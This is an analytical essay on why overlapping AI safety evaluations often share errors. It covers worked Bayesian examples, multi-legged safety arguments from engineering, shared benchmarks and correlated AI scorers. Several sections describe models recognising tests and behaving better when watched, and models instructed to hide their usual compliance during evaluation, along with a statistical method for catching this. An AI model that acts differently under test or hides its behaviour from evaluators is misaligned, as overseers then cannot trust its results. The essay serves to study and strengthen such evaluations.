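2. Overlapping checks make the same mistakes, so a dangerous model that gets past one will often get past the other.
3. People treat two passes as two separate pieces of evidence.
4. They therefore become more confident in the model than the evidence justifies.

AI safety frameworks overlap. The leading companies' biology thresholds have similar wording, their evaluations share some question sets, and a developer can use one document to meet much of what two states' laws require.

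Overlapping checks don't necessarily make the same mistakes. GPT-6 Astra reached the indicative threshold on one of OpenAI's two laboratory-protocol tests but not on the other, though both cover the same skill. The argument therefore needs evidence that the checks' errors coincide.

Studies of benchmarks don't show whether buyers and regulators count two passes as separate evidence. It is plausible that they do, because some researchers make a similar assumption. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes the use of panels of AI models to vote on how good an answer is, on the assumption that models from different companies will make different errors.

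If people do make this assumption, the size of their mistake depends on how often both checks miss the same dangerous model.

### A worked example

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones pass each check. After one check, 855 safe models and 30 dangerous ones have passed, so a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 3.4% (30 of 885).

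If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first check's, it passes 9 of the 30 remaining dangerous models (30%) and about 812 of the 855 remaining safe ones (95%). The chance that a model passing both checks is dangerous falls to 9/821, or 1.1%.

Suppose instead that a common cause, such as a model detecting that it is being tested, makes both checks miss the same 20 of the 100 dangerous models. Each check still misses 30 in total, so it misses 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. If the two checks' misses among those 80 are unrelated, the second check misses 12.5% of the 10 that the first missed, or 1.25 models. With the shared 20, that makes 21.25 dangerous models among the 833.5 that pass both checks, so the chance that a model passing both is dangerous falls only to 2.5%.

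A duplicate check passes exactly the same 885 models as the first, so the chance of danger stays at 3.4%.

| How the checks' errors are related | Dangerous models that pass both | Safe models that pass both | Chance of passing B after passing A | Chance of danger after two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 9 | 812 | 92.8% | 1.1% |
| Common cause in 20% of dangerous models | 21 | 812 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
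| Duplicate | 30 | 855 | 100% | 3.4% |

A buyer who assumes the errors are unrelated when they have a common cause will underestimate the model's danger by more than half. Records of past results would hardly help the buyer notice the mistake, because the chance of passing B after passing A is almost the same in the first two rows, and distinguishing 92.8% from 94.2% would take results from thousands of models.

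More checks with the same weakness don't help either. A third pass leaves the chance that a passing model is dangerous at 2.5%, and a fourth raises it slightly, to 2.7%. By then, almost all the dangerous models still passing are the 20 that pass every check because of the common cause, while each new check wrongly fails another 5% of the safe models.

### Two lines of evidence in safety engineering

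Engineers studied this problem long before AI frameworks existed. The safety case for Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station used two lines of evidence about its protection system software: how the developers had built it and how the finished product performed under direct evaluation. Engineers call this a multi-legged argument.

*On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) calculates how much confidence a second leg might add. Each leg combines evidence with an assumption, for example that the tests resemble real use. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a leg's assumption is wrong, and a 10% chance that the safety claim is false even if the assumption is right. If the claim is treated as false whenever the assumption is wrong, the doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so one leg provides 81% confidence.

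With two such legs, the worst case is that both assumptions are wrong. If the chance of that is r, the doubt is r + (1 − r) × 0.1. This is cautious because it uses the same 0.1 whether one leg is sound or both are.

| Chance that both assumptions are wrong | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 1% (unrelated) | 89.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 10% (they always fail together) | 81% |

More evidence of the same kind can't remove doubt about the assumption behind it. Even perfect test results would leave one leg at 90% confidence. Similarly, doubling the number of questions in a virology test doesn't check whether the model tried its best.

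Legs of different kinds can add much more confidence. In another of Bloomfield and Littlewood's examples, statistical testing alone gives 81% confidence and a mathematical proof alone gives 90%, but together they give 98.1% if their assumptions are unrelated. Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that the assumptions would be unrelated. Engineers who find one assumption wrong have learned that they don't understand the system well, which is a reason to doubt the others.

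Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a fuller model. One leg is a long run of tests in which an "oracle" decides whether each result is correct, much as a scorer does in AI testing. The other is a proof that the software matches its specification. In their most encouraging example, each leg alone leaves about 12% doubt, and the two together leave 4.5%.

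That example is more favourable than it looks. Littlewood and Wright describe the two assumptions as positively associated, but with the probabilities they print, the specification and the oracle are *less* likely to be wrong together than if they were unrelated. Putting other values into their formula, while keeping each assumption's own chance of being wrong, gives much less encouraging results:

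| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Doubt after the proof alone | Doubt after testing alone | Doubt after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (their example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% (unrelated) | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| 25% (tend to fail together) | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

In the last row, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt.

A second leg can even lower confidence. In another of their examples, engineers begin 80.0% confident that the software is safe enough. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence would be 96.7%, lower than with the tests alone.

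This happens because the engineers expect fewer than 1% of systems to be flawless. Flawed software will almost never pass the proof if the specification is correct, but any software will pass if it is wrong. A successful proof therefore raises the chance that the specification is wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. A wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the proof also casts doubt on the 10,006 successful tests.

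Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they don't claim that real experts would reason this way. Still, something similar could happen with AI. If a model got a perfect score on a test that is usually hard even for good models, reviewers might suspect that it had seen the questions in training, and so doubt its results on other tests that use the same questions.

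Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines part of an argument that a model is safe from misuse in cyberattacks. It conjectures that high confidence would be very hard to reach, especially where experts must judge uncertain future events. It suggests studying arguments with several diverse lines of support.

### Shared questions and shared gaps

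Two frameworks that use the same questions share any flaw in them. If the questions are public, a model may also have been trained on them. This could make it look more capable than it is on a test of dangerous knowledge, or safer than it is on a refusal test, if it has learned to refuse the published wording but still answers the same request in other words. A second framework might reveal these errors if it uses its own unpublished questions, but not if it reuses the first framework's.

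A second benchmark with new questions doesn't help detect a danger that both benchmarks leave out. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) test only for known risks, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 look for new forms of known risks, and only two look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. A model with an unforeseen flaw could therefore pass nearly all of them. Only 34% of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out, so anyone combining several may not know whether they all miss the same risk.

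The benchmarks also tend to count results in the same way. For 79% of them, the main or only result is a simple proportion, such as the share of requests a model refuses, which ignores how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. After adjusting for how common each type is in real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimate that harmful answers to hateful requests would be about six times as frequent as harmful answers to self-harm requests. If two frameworks both reported plain refusal rates, their results would agree, but neither would show the size of this difference.

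These figures describe published benchmarks, whereas companies' own evaluations often include open-ended attacks by human testers, which can find unexpected failures. Having most tests cover known dangers is sensible, but adding another benchmark of the usual kind does little to reduce the chance of an unforeseen failure.

### Scorers that make the same mistakes

A scorer that misses politely worded harmful advice will miss it in every framework that uses that scorer. Sharing a scorer is common. Three of the five benchmarks in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's crossed experiment used GPT-4o-mini as the scorer. Using a different AI model to score each framework would only partly fix this, because different models make many of the same mistakes.

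Kohli measured how much independence a varied panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The number of independent votes that the panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind could never bring it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

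All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The whole panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

If two frameworks' misses had a correlation of 0.391 in the worked example, about 17 dangerous models would pass both checks, and a second pass would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to 2.1%. This is only an illustration, because judging sentence pairs is quite different from judging danger. People also disagree on many of Kohli's items, so some of the judges' "errors" may be reasonable readings. But differences in item difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained little of the panel's shortfall.

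Shared errors appear in other fields too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

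Using better models as scorers might not make them more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Better scorers would make fewer mistakes, but they might share a larger proportion of them. The study also found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no direct link between them. Choosing scorers from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence. Human experts could grade a sample of the same answers to show which mistakes the AI scorers share.

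### Test recognition

Changing the questions and the scorer doesn't help if a model behaves well whenever it notices a test. Such a model could pass every framework's behaviour tests and then act differently with real users.

Test recognition is no longer limited to a few developers' models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no test recognition to nearly the level of American models within a few months. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

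It is much less clear how much test recognition changes results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that influence a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

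The 43% therefore can't replace the 20% in the worked example. A model may recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, which is what Anthropic says it wants Claude to do. Some tests are also harder to recognise than others, so a second framework with more realistic scenarios could catch a model that behaved well only in obvious tests. To measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers would need to compare its behaviour in matched scenarios that it does and doesn't take for tests.

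### Detecting models that hide their usual behaviour

Statistical methods can sometimes reveal that a model is not answering a test as it normally would. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used person-fit, a measure psychologists developed to spot cheating and careless answers in human exams. It shows whether a model's pattern of answers is plausible given its overall score. A model that safely handles 70% of harmful requests should handle most of the easy ones and fail on some of the hard ones. If it handles the hard ones and fails on the easy ones, the pattern is odd even though the score is still 70%.

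To test the method, the researchers gave models hidden instructions that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The models underperformed by hiding how readily they would normally comply with harmful requests. The researchers set the cut-off so that person-fit would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models.

| When the model was extra cautious | Share of runs that person-fit flagged |
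|---|---|
| Only on the type of harm it normally handled worst | 90% |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every request | 35% |

Person-fit mostly misses a model that is cautious on every request, because its answers look like those of a model that really is safer. A second method compares the model's result on a 40-item test with its earlier results. This method flagged 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, and the two methods together flagged 94% to 97% of runs of every type.

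The comparison requires an earlier record of how the model normally behaves. A new model has none, and a model that has recognised every test since its release has only a misleading one. The researchers instructed their models to change behaviour, and warn that a model trained to deceive might vary its answers more cleverly. They tested the method on refusals, so it may not work for a model that hides dangerous knowledge.

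A person-fit flag is a reason to investigate a model further rather than to fail it, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. If 5 of 100 models hide their behaviour, and person-fit flags 90% of those and about 10% of the rest, it will flag 4 or 5 models that are hiding their behaviour and 9 or 10 that aren't. Only about a third of the flagged models would be hiding anything.

### What overlap is good for

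Repeating a test is often the best way to find a mistake in the first run. Singapore's testers found the fault in their software because the American and British teams had run the same mathematics test. If each team had used its own questions, Singapore's low score would have looked like an ordinary difference between tests.

Overlap can also narrow a dispute. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. Because they agreed on that, they could focus on why later models behaved better.

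Shared questions can also help confirm that two testers examined the same model, which is uncertain when they use an online service that can change without notice. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put 500 questions to each of 16 such services and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models by comparing the answers with earlier records.

The overlap needn't be large. The same researchers selected 25 questions for each of their three factors and tried them on models they had not used in the selection. The short tests ranked the models much as the full set did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Two frameworks could share 75 such questions to make their results comparable and otherwise use different ones. They would have to keep the shared questions secret or replace them regularly, because a developer could easily train a model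 on so few.

Replication still can't remove an error that everyone shares. Bloomfield and Littlewood mention a study of more than a century of measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light. Physicists repeated one another's experiments and reviewed one another's work, but they overestimated how accurate their measurements were.

### When two checks disagree

A buyer usually learns more from a failure after a pass than from a second pass. In the worked example with unrelated errors, a model that has passed one check has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. A second pass lowers that chance to 1.1%, but failing the second check raises it to 33%, because 21 dangerous models and about 43 safe ones pass the first check and fail the second. Even with the common cause, a failure raises it to 17%.

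The failure is so informative in this example because safe models rarely fail the second check. If that check failed 30% of safe models instead of 5%, a failure would raise the chance that the model is dangerous only to 7.6%. A buyer therefore needs to know how often safe models fail a check before deciding how much a failure matters.

When two checks disagree, testers also have a reason to find out whether one was wrong or the other found a real weakness. They rarely investigate when a system passes both, so an error shared by the two checks can go unnoticed.

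Failures are even more informative when the model suspects it is being tested. That suspicion gives it a reason to behave well, so good behaviour may not carry over to real use, and bad behaviour is harder to excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation might be simulated.

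### Requiring a pass on every framework

Requiring a model to pass several checks can stop dangerous models that one check would miss, even if the checks share weaknesses. In the worked example, one check lets through 30 dangerous models. Requiring a second reduces that to 9 if the two checks' errors are unrelated and to 21 if the errors have a common cause, while a duplicate of the first check leaves it at 30. Adding a required check can't let through a dangerous model that the others would have stopped. This is true even of the fourth check, which raised the *proportion* of dangerous models among those that passed, but only by rejecting safe ones.

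One check wrongly rejects 45 of the 900 safe models, and adding a second check whose errors are unrelated raises that to about 88. Whether stopping 21 more dangerous models justifies rejecting 43 more safe ones depends on how much harm the dangerous ones would do.

A second framework reduces assurance if a developer needs only one pass and can choose which framework to use. If the two checks' errors are unrelated, 51 of the 100 dangerous models would pass at least one check, compared with 30 if there were only one. Among models with at least one pass, 5.4% would be dangerous. A buyer who sees a single pass should therefore ask which other checks the model took and whether it failed any.
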